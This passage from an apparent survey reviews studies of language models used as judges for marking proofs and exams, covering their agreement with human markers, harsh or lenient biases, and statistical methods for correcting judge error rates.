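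This check makes a large effect unlikely, because the experts' agreement with o4-mini would have risen sharply if they had simply started to follow it. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If, for example, the experts marked 400 proofs before the change and agreed with o4-mini on 84 percent of them, which is about its accuracy on the test proofs, a shift of three percentage points would fall within the margin of error even with thousands of proofs marked afterwards. The proofs also changed during the project, as the researchers added problems from harder competitions and replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs.

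Agreement with o4-mini is also hard to interpret, since a small increase could mean that the experts had become more accurate or that o4-mini had influenced them too much. If the lists cut the experts' error rate from 7 to 5 percent, and their errors were independent of o4-mini's, agreement would rise by about 1.4 points. The check was probably not sensitive enough to detect either effect.

Other effects might not change overall agreement. A list of minor complaints could make experts stricter. They would then agree more with o4-mini on the proofs it rejects and less on those it accepts. Experts might also concentrate on the four passages in the list and read the rest less carefully. In one part of the project, where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs, the researchers guarded against bias by hiding its lists from the experts who marked the results.

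The same concerns apply to teaching assistants who mark with a model's help. A direct test would take fairly little extra work. For the proofs that already had two markers, the researchers could have shown the list to only one marker, chosen at random, and compared the two sets of marks. To learn whether a list draws attention away from the rest of a proof, they could plant an error in a correct proof, mention it to half of the experts who get a list, and leave it out for the others. The list would be doing harm if experts whose list omitted the error found it less often than experts who had no list.

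## Automatic marking in courses and competitions

Judges have had different problems in university courses and in competitions. In a course, a judge has to match the marking of teaching assistants, who know what the lecturer has covered and which steps students may leave out, whereas a competition proof has to be complete without that context.

### A proof-based course

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared OpenAI's o3-mini with teaching assistants in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. They took the hardest proof question from one assignment, which had five parts that built on each other, and sampled 30 students' answers. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and o3-mini each marked every answer. Two copies of o3-mini marked each answer independently, using the rubric and the instructor's solution, and a third copy chose the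 better result.

The course's rubrics describe levels of quality. In a typical rubric, a fully correct solution earns 8 points, one with all the main ideas but minor gaps earns 6.5, and one with significant partial progress earns 5. The table shows how often two markers gave a solution the same quality level.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
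|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% | 96.7% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All | 86.7% | 67.3% | 62.7% |

On the last part, the two graduate assistants chose the same level for 28 of the 30 answers, while the model matched each of them on only 10. This part accounts for much of the overall gap. On the first four parts, the assistants agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, and the model agreed with them 76 percent of the time.

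When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but chosen a lower level than the assistant did. Such disagreements can arise because the rubric requires the marker to decide whether a mistake is minor. The model also required steps that the course allowed students to skip. It sometimes chose a lower level because a student's approach differed from the instructor's, although the prompt stated in capitals that the two did not have to match.

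The paper gives no average marks, so it doesn't show how many points students lost because of this harshness. An earlier trial in the same course suggests that the effect was considerable. On long proofs without mistakes, o3-mini chose the same level as the human marker only 52 percent of the time, and its other marks were almost certainly too low because the proofs were flawless. When the prompt contained a graded example instead of the instructor's solution, agreement fell to 5 percent. The trial included only two problems with long proofs.

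Errors carried over from earlier parts may explain some of the disagreement on the last part. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, describe a strong student at ETH Zurich who made a sign error at the start of an exam problem and calculated correctly from there. The teaching assistant gave points for the later work, but GPT-5 marked the next step wrong as well. The researchers found that GPT-5 was generally unable to award such points. Mahinpei and colleagues also think people are more forgiving when mistakes build up across parts, but they did not count how often this happened.

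The second half of their study examined whether assistants would find the model's written feedback useful. It did not test whether seeing the feedback changes assistants' marks. Thirteen people who had previously assisted in the course ranked feedback from the model and the two assistants, without knowing who wrote it, alongside the option of writing their own.

When both assistants had left feedback, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings and the graduate assistant's in 25. But the model's also came last in 23, and its average rank was slightly worse (2.46, compared with 2.35). When neither assistant had left feedback, participants preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 rankings. They liked the model's detailed comments on answers with major errors but found its comments on correct answers too long. A marker that insists on every step being explicit will give harsh marks, but its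 comments can be useful to a student whose proof has gone wrong.

### A discrete mathematics exam

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six model configurations mark 28 students' answers to seven open questions. They began with a strict prompt that required explicit evidence and complete justification. In preliminary results, it sometimes led to harsh deductions and no credit for valid partial reasoning, so they added a lenient prompt that told the models to reward valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation, but not to infer reasoning that the student had not written. The table shows the average difference in points between the models' marks and the human marks.

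| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, lenient | Whole exam, strict | Whole exam, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

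The lenient prompt reduced every model's error, but the errors were still large. The paper's figures imply that the best and worst students were only about 30 points apart. If the human marks roughly followed a bell curve, a marker who gave everyone the class average would have been off by about 6 points, less than any of the models.

Under the strict prompt, errors on single questions mostly did not cancel out in the total. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's errors on the seven questions add up to about 16 points per student, and its totals were off by almost exactly that much. It must have erred in the same direction on nearly every question, as an overly harsh marker would. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error for the whole exam is slightly larger than the sum of its errors on the questions, so the totals may also contain some other discrepancy.

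The lenient prompt brought the marks closer to the right level without clearly improving the ranking of students. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals and the human totals was 0.58 with the strict prompt and 0.34 with the lenient one, although a difference of this size could be due to chance with 28 students. The correlation hardly changed for the ChatGPT and Claude models. The study had no second set of human marks, so we can't tell how closely another teacher would have matched the first.

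Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had two human marks for every student on two large computer science exams in Saudi Arabia. They added a short introduction to the prompt, telling the model to be harsh, award the lowest defensible score and never give partial credit for code that did not run. On the first exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them gave nearly every student zero. In a follow-up with three models, the ban on partial credit alone made two of them give nearly every student zero.

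On the second exam, the same introduction improved the marking of only seven of the 17 models, because most had been too generous with the ordinary prompt. A prompt that corrects the marks on one exam can therefore distort them on another. Among the best results, Gemini 3 Flash with the ordinary prompt was off by 1.64 points on the first exam, while the two human markers differed by 2.61. It still did better than a human marker when the researchers compared both with the same second marker.

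Kortemeyer and colleagues tried to identify which of GPT-5's marks a course could accept without checking. They used the rest of GPT-5's marks to estimate how likely each student was to earn each point, and accepted a mark only if it was close to that estimate. They also sent every item that GPT-5 had marked as incorrect to a person. The accepted marks followed the teaching assistants' marks much more closely (R² rose from 0.85 to 0.95), but people still had to mark about 70 percent of the items.

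### A jury for olympiad proofs

MathArena is a platform that tests language models on mathematics. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe how its team marked models' solutions to the 2026 USAMO:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions. Some drafts rejected even small variations on a valid approach, so the researchers revised most of them heavily.
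2. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing its mathematics, so that differences in style would have less influence on the marks.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each marked the proof from 0 to 7 and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were within one point of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. (Because of a bug, the pipeline also treated a gap of two points as agreement.)
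4. The researchers reviewed every solution by hand, with the judges' explanations available to them.

They took the lowest mark because, in their experience, judges tend to be too generous. The table shows the share of points that three models' solutions received after human review, from the jury, and from each judge alone.

| Marked by | Solutions by GPT-5.4 | Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 |
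|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Claude alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |

Gemini and Claude gave too many points to the weaker solutions, while the jury and GPT-5.4 alone each came within a percentage point of the human marks. The jury's accuracy on these solutions may therefore be due more to GPT-5.4 than to having three judges.

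The human marks were also not independent of the jury's. Many solutions to the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, and for these the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together found every flaw. If all three had missed an error, the reviewers would probably have missed it too.

The researchers at first underestimated how much the rubrics mattered. Small faults in wording often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. The paper gives no examples, but a rubric might award two points for "an induction on n", and a judge that took this literally could refuse them to a student who made the same argument by deriving a contradiction from a smallest counterexample. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a rubric reduced judges' errors more than a reference solution did, but judges that rely so heavily on a rubric will also follow its mistakes.

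### False alarms in a classroom product

MagicSchool makes AI tools that help teachers plan lessons and give students feedback on their writing. Its monitoring system uses 21 judges to check the tools' replies, not to mark students. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a mishandled sign of distress. Analysts then read the flagged replies and decide whether to change the product.

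Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that most of the judges' flags were false alarms. On a test set of 2,482 artificial cases, only 24 of the 4,002 flags (0.6 percent) were right. After a redesign, the judges raised 88 flags, and 43 of them (49 percent) were right.

The first figure is so poor because real failures were rare. The judges were right in most checks. Running 21 judges on 2,482 cases takes about 52,000 checks, and the judges raised false alarms in fewer than 8 percent of them. If there were 43 real failures, the most that either version found, only about one check in 1,200 involved one. Even a judge that caught every failure and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the sound replies would then be right only about 8 percent of the times it raised a flag. To get near 50 percent, the system had to cut its false alarms to less than one in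 a thousand checks.

MagicSchool made three changes. It chose the best model for each judge, softened most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted, and had many of the judges check a reply up to five times, raising a flag only if every run found a failure. For example, the old rubric on praise called for a flag after three flattering phrases, while the new one requires at least five that visibly crowd out the educational content.

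Repetition removes false alarms only if they vary from run to run. In an early trial on three of the judges, requiring three runs to agree cut their flags by about 40 percent on average, which suggests that many of the false alarms must have recurred across runs. Rohlfs and colleagues believe that most of the improvement came from the new rubrics.

Requiring unanimity can also hide real failures. If a judge flags a failure 90 percent of the time and its runs are independent, all five runs will flag it only 59 percent of the time. To guard against this, the company wrote 570 blatant failures. The redesigned judges caught all of them, but this doesn't show how many milder failures they miss.

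The improvement from 0.6 to 49 percent is also less certain than it looks. The company tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the result. It checked all 88 later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones. If those rules wrongly dismissed 40 real failures, the first figure should have been 1.6 percent. Even so, the redesign clearly left analysts with far fewer false alarms to read.

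### Harsh on students, generous to models

Judges marked students too harshly in the proof-based course and, with the strict prompt, in the discrete mathematics exam. In earlier experiments, such as QEDBench and the 2025 USAMO study, judges were too generous to proofs written by models.

In other courses, models were sometimes harsher than human markers and sometimes more generous. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, had GPT-4.1 mini mark 3,945 answers to calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. Its marks were 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants' on average, and lower on nine of the ten quizzes. At ETH Zurich, GPT-5 gave students an average of 7.89 points and the assistants gave 7.35. Most of the open models in the Saudi study were also too generous on the second exam.

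Some of the harshness comes from the instructions in the prompt. Sapkota and Murshed reduced it by changing the prompt, and the Saudi study shows that a few strict sentences can make the marking much worse. But the published prompt from the proof-based course contained no instruction to be strict.

Handwriting is another possible cause. GPT-4.1 mini had to transcribe the Irvine quizzes before marking them, a step that proofs written by models don't need. Reviewers found problems in 12 percent of the transcriptions, and a misread symbol is more likely to make a correct line look wrong than to hide an error.

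Some of the automatic marking may look harsh only because teaching assistants were lenient, which Yu and colleagues consider one of the main reasons for the larger gaps. But human markers can also be too strict. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten university exams and reviewed 19 disputed marks. The review raised 11 of the human marks and changed seven of the agent's, lowering most of those seven because the agent had given credit for keywords.

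The way a solution is presented probably also affects its mark. Apart from transcription problems, the Irvine reviewers found two main kinds of error in the model's marking. It deducted points for valid methods that the rubric did not list, and it was too lenient toward wrong reasoning that followed the familiar steps. The first error penalizes students who skip steps or take an unusual route, and the second rewards models that write polished but flawed proofs. The same judge, applying the same standards, could therefore be harsh in a course and generous in an experiment.

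MagicSchool's judges fit this explanation, although they checked only replies from a model. They were too quick to criticize how a reply was written and too often missed mathematical errors. Before the redesign, the judge that looked for shallow replies flagged 55 percent of the test cases, nearly all of them wrongly. The judge that looked for mathematical errors caught only 73 percent of the blatant ones written to test it.

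The limited range of marks may explain part of the contrast. A judge can only err by marking a perfect answer too low or a worthless one too high. Nearly all the 2025 USAMO proofs deserved close to zero, whereas many answers in a course are largely right. The ETH exam shows this pattern. GPT-5 tended to give about one point too many to students whom the assistants had given almost nothing, but this excess shrank as the assistants' marks rose and disappeared at about 14 points.

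The range of marks can't explain everything, though. The IMO-Bench judge gave full marks to about 92 percent of correct proofs by models, while o3-mini gave the top level to only about half of the students' flawless proofs. The judges and rubrics were different, so this is only a loose comparison. For a better one, researchers could borrow MathArena's rewriting step and have a judge mark students' flawless proofs as written and then again in the standard format. If the marks rose, presentation would be at least part of the reason for the low marks.

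## Estimating a judge's errors and correcting for them

Someone who knows how often a judge errs in each direction can correct its overall pass rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose a share t of the proofs in a set is sound. The judge passes the sound proofs, apart from those it wrongly fails, and it also passes some of the flawed ones:

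observed pass rate = (1 − false fail rate) × t + false pass rate × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (observed pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false fail rate − false pass rate)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

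In *QEDBench*, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3 percent of the sound ones. Its observed pass rate is therefore 0.396 + 0.481t, where t is the share of proofs that are sound.

| Proofs that are sound | Pass rate DeepSeek-V3 would report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39.6% |
| 20% | 49.2% |
| 67.7% (the actual share) | 72.2% |
| 90% | 82.9% |
| 100% | 87.7% |

At the actual share of sound proofs, the judge would wrongly pass 128 out of 1,000 proofs and wrongly fail 83. These errors partly cancel out, so the number it passes is only 45 too high. On a set with 20 percent sound proofs, the same judge would report more than twice the true share. On a set with more than about 76 percent, it would report too low a share. A judge with fixed error rates can therefore overestimate the share of sound proofs in a weak group and underestimate it in a strong one.

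DeepSeek-V3's judgments also shrink real differences between models to 48.1 percent of their size. If one model's share of sound proofs is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the measured gap will be about 4.8 points. The order of the models stays the same, but a small improvement is easier to miss.

### When error rates differ between models

All of this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. Suppose that 60 percent of each model's proofs are sound for models A and B, but B's flawed proofs are more polished, so DeepSeek-V3 passes 49.6 percent of them, compared with 39.6 percent of A's. The judge will then pass 68.5 percent of all A's proofs and 72.5 percent of B's. A researcher who corrects both figures with A's error rates will divide this false gap of 4 points by 0.481, increasing it to more than 8 points.

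Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two judges marked the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95 percent intervals for the estimates.

| | Biology | Math |
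|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful, because Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction's denominator, known as Youden's J, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

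A careful researcher would have seen a problem in the biology figures, but the math figures look much better. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when it had almost none. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

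### How many solutions people have to mark

People have to mark some of the solutions to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose experts mark 200 randomly chosen proofs from a set like QEDBench's and find 135 sound and 65 flawed. An error rate r measured on m proofs has a 95 percent interval of roughly r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/m). DeepSeek-V3's false fail rate would then be 12.3 percent, give or take 5.5 points, and its false pass rate 39.6 percent, give or take 11.9. Narrowing the margin on the false pass rate to 5 points would take about 370 flawed proofs, and the experts would have to mark more than 1,100 proofs to find that many.

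The correction makes this uncertainty larger. Write p for the observed pass rate on n new proofs, g for the false pass rate measured on m₀ flawed proofs, and f for the false fail rate measured on m₁ sound ones. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate as

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² g(1 − g)/m₀ + t² f(1 − f)/m₁ ) / (1 − f − g)

If DeepSeek-V3 passes 72.2 percent of 1,000 new proofs, the corrected estimate is 67.7 percent, with a standard error of 6.4 points and an interval from about 55 to 80 percent. Having the judge mark a million proofs would only reduce the margin of error from 12.6 points to 11.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human marks.

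Those 200 marks could also have given a direct estimate of the share of sound proofs. With a random sample of 200 proofs, 67.7 percent of them sound, that estimate has a margin of error of only 6.5 points. Correcting DeepSeek-V3's pass rate gives an estimate about half as precise as one based on the marks alone.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the human marks alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal and half the solutions are sound, each rate must be below about 15 percent. If 90 percent are sound, the limit falls to about 7 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another chat benchmark, AlpacaEval.

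Their paper also gives an example in which about 200 human-marked items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favorable because the judge passes 30 percent of the solutions, the same as its false pass rate, so the corrected estimate is zero and the interval can extend only upward. If the same judge passed 70 percent, the formula would give an interval about 17 points wide. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the corrected win rates had little bias, but their intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

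The calculation treats the human marks as correct, and errors in those marks matter most when flawed solutions are rare. The experts who graded the Open Proof Corpus probably misgraded about 5 percent of proofs. If 90 out of 100 proofs are sound, experts with that error rate will mark about 14 as flawed, including 4.5 that are sound. A perfect judge would pass those 4.5 and so appear to have a false pass rate of 32 percent.

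### Combining human marks with judge scores

The correction formula uses the human marks only to measure the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses them as direct evidence of how many solutions are sound. In a later version called PPI++, the estimate is

experts' pass rate on the marked proofs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other proofs − judge's pass rate on the marked proofs)

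Suppose the experts pass 70 percent of 200 proofs. The judge passes 75 percent of the same proofs but only 72.2 percent of the many others. The 200 proofs were apparently a little better than average, so the experts' figure should be lowered by the 2.8-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. For DeepSeek-V3 the best weight is about 0.52, which gives 70 − 0.52 × 2.8, or 68.5 percent. If a judge's verdicts had nothing to do with soundness, the best weight would be zero and the experts' figure would not change. With the best weight, the method is therefore never less precise than the human marks alone.

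In Fiedler's math comparison, PPI++ put the difference between the models at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9 that includes the true value. In biology it at least favored the right model, but its estimate of +14.9 was three times the true difference, and the interval started at +5.9. PPI++ also needs human marks for each model's own answers, so every new model requires more human marking.

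The human-marked proofs must also resemble the rest. Suppose a teacher measures DeepSeek-V3's bias on last year's proofs, of which 67.7 percent were sound, and finds that it overestimates the share of sound proofs by 4.5 percentage points. This year only 20 percent are sound, but the judge marks 49.2 percent as sound. Subtracting last year's bias gives 44.7 percent, still far too high. The correction formula gives the correct 20 percent if the judge's two error rates have stayed the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But a weaker class may also make different mistakes, which could change those error rates and make both methods unreliable.

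*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a third method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. It can also divide the solutions into groups that differ in how well the judge performs.

### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much human marking a judge can save when researchers correct for its bias. They proved a limit for cases where the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and people mark a random sample. With any unbiased method, even unlimited judge scores help no more than multiplying the number of human marks by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones.

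For DeepSeek-V3 on QEDBench, ρ is about 0.50, so the factor is 1.34. Two hundred human marks combined with any number of judge scores give about the same precision as 267 human marks alone, and the margin of error falls from 6.5 points to 5.6.

Their main result concerns new models that are better than the judge. The factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. An invented example shows why. A model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and the judge also makes 10 errors. The factor is highest if the judge catches all 10 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10 right ones. Only half of its 20 rejections are then correct, and the factor is 1.8. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, the factor is about 1.25.

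With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little.

Dorner and colleagues point out that judges could save more on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. DeepSeek-V3's figures on QEDBench are not encouraging for proofs, which might seem to be such a task. Its verdicts were right about 79 percent of the time, while only 67.7 percent of the proofs were sound, so the limit of 2 does not apply, but the factor is still only 1.34.

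Uncorrected scores can also rank models in the wrong order. A judge with 90 percent agreement can reverse a true gap of almost 20 points if it errs in opposite directions for two models. This is most likely when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key, because a better model loses points wherever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. If several models correctly answer every question the judge does, and differ only in how many of the remaining questions they get right, the best model can receive the lowest score.

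### Whether a judge can replace a human marker

A teacher may care less about the overall pass rate than about whether the judge could replace one of the markers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for this. It needs at least three people, who usually have to mark the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose three teachers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each grade the same 100 proofs as pass or fail. With Ana left out, the test compares how well she and the judge agree with Ben and Carla on each proof. The judge might agree better on 10 proofs and Ana on 15, and they might tie on the other 75. The judge then does at least as well as Ana on 85 proofs, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 90.

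Human marking costs more, so the test allows the judge to be slightly worse. The judge beats Ana if her advantage, here 5 percentage points, is significantly smaller than an allowance called ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled markers and 10 for untrained online workers. The standard error here is about 5 points, so Ana's advantage is three standard errors below an allowance of 20, which is enough for the judge to beat her, but only one below an allowance of 10, which is not. The test then repeats the comparison with Ben and Carla and adjusts for having made several comparisons. The judge passes if its winning rate, the share of people it beats, is at least 0.5.

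Whether a judge passes therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. Across the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, nearly all judges failed when ε was below 5 points and nearly all passed when it was above 30.

None of their six models, which included GPT-4o, passed the test on MT-Bench, even with the 20-point allowance for experts. The raters often disagreed, which makes the test hard to pass even for a good judge, and most comparisons in this sample had only about two votes, so there was usually just one other person's opinion to compare against. The result may therefore not contradict the claim by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, although it seems to.

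A judge can pass this test and still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for pass-or-fail marks, the judge that scores best on this test always gives the majority's verdict, even when the majority is wrong. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer version, has the same limitation. It works when different people have marked different items, and it often needs only about 100 items.

### A test on German law exams

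In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) used the test to check the judge for a benchmark of German legal reasoning. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored answers to exam cases out of 100, using a detailed rubric and a reference solution. The check used 15 cases with three solutions each: one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution without knowing its origin. Each case's author also marked its solutions.

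The judge's average score differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 points. Errors in opposite directions again cancelled out, since the typical gap on a single solution was 10.8 points. The reviewers disagreed with each other even more, with 23.9 points between the highest and lowest mark on an average solution.

In one version of the test, the judge had to come about as close to the case author's mark as each of the five reviewers did. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini did this for three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, and passed. On model-written solutions, its winning rate was 0.00, which is a problem because the benchmark's main purpose is to rank models.

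The zero is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems, because beating a reviewer requires a statistically significant result and each reviewer marked only about nine of the 15 model-written solutions. A judge as good as the reviewers could easily fail with so few. The judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.64 on these solutions and 0.76 overall, a difference that could also be due to chance. All six judges that Nagl and colleagues tried did worse on the model-written solutions, but they all marked the same 15 texts.

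The judge's pass is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for its winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the 20-point allowance they used here stricter than the 15 points they used elsewhere, but a larger allowance makes the test easier to pass.

### When to repeat the check

Error rates estimated for a judge may no longer apply if the judge, the solutions it marks or its instructions change.

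The need to re-estimate error rates is clearest when the judge model changes. In QEDBench, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the same proofs that DeepSeek-V3 had marked. Correcting this figure with DeepSeek-V3's error rates would imply that 105 percent of the proofs were sound. Estimating the new judge's error rates takes little extra work, because it can mark the proofs that people have already marked. When Nagl and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.4-mini, they scored every solution again.

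A change in the rubric or prompt can shift a judge's error rates even if the model stays the same, as QEDBench's stricter rubric did for DeepSeek-V3. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge became more lenient when most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances, but agreed no better with people. When most were rejections, it did not become stricter to the same degree. The old human marks are still usable if only the prompt changes, but people have to mark the proofs again if a new rubric changes what counts as a sound proof.

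New kinds of solutions always need new human marks. Even a different field of mathematics can require them, as QEDBench showed in its contrast between combinatorics and complex analysis. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each subject area separately, but Nagl and colleagues could not do this for civil, criminal and public law because each reviewer had marked only three to seven solutions in each area.
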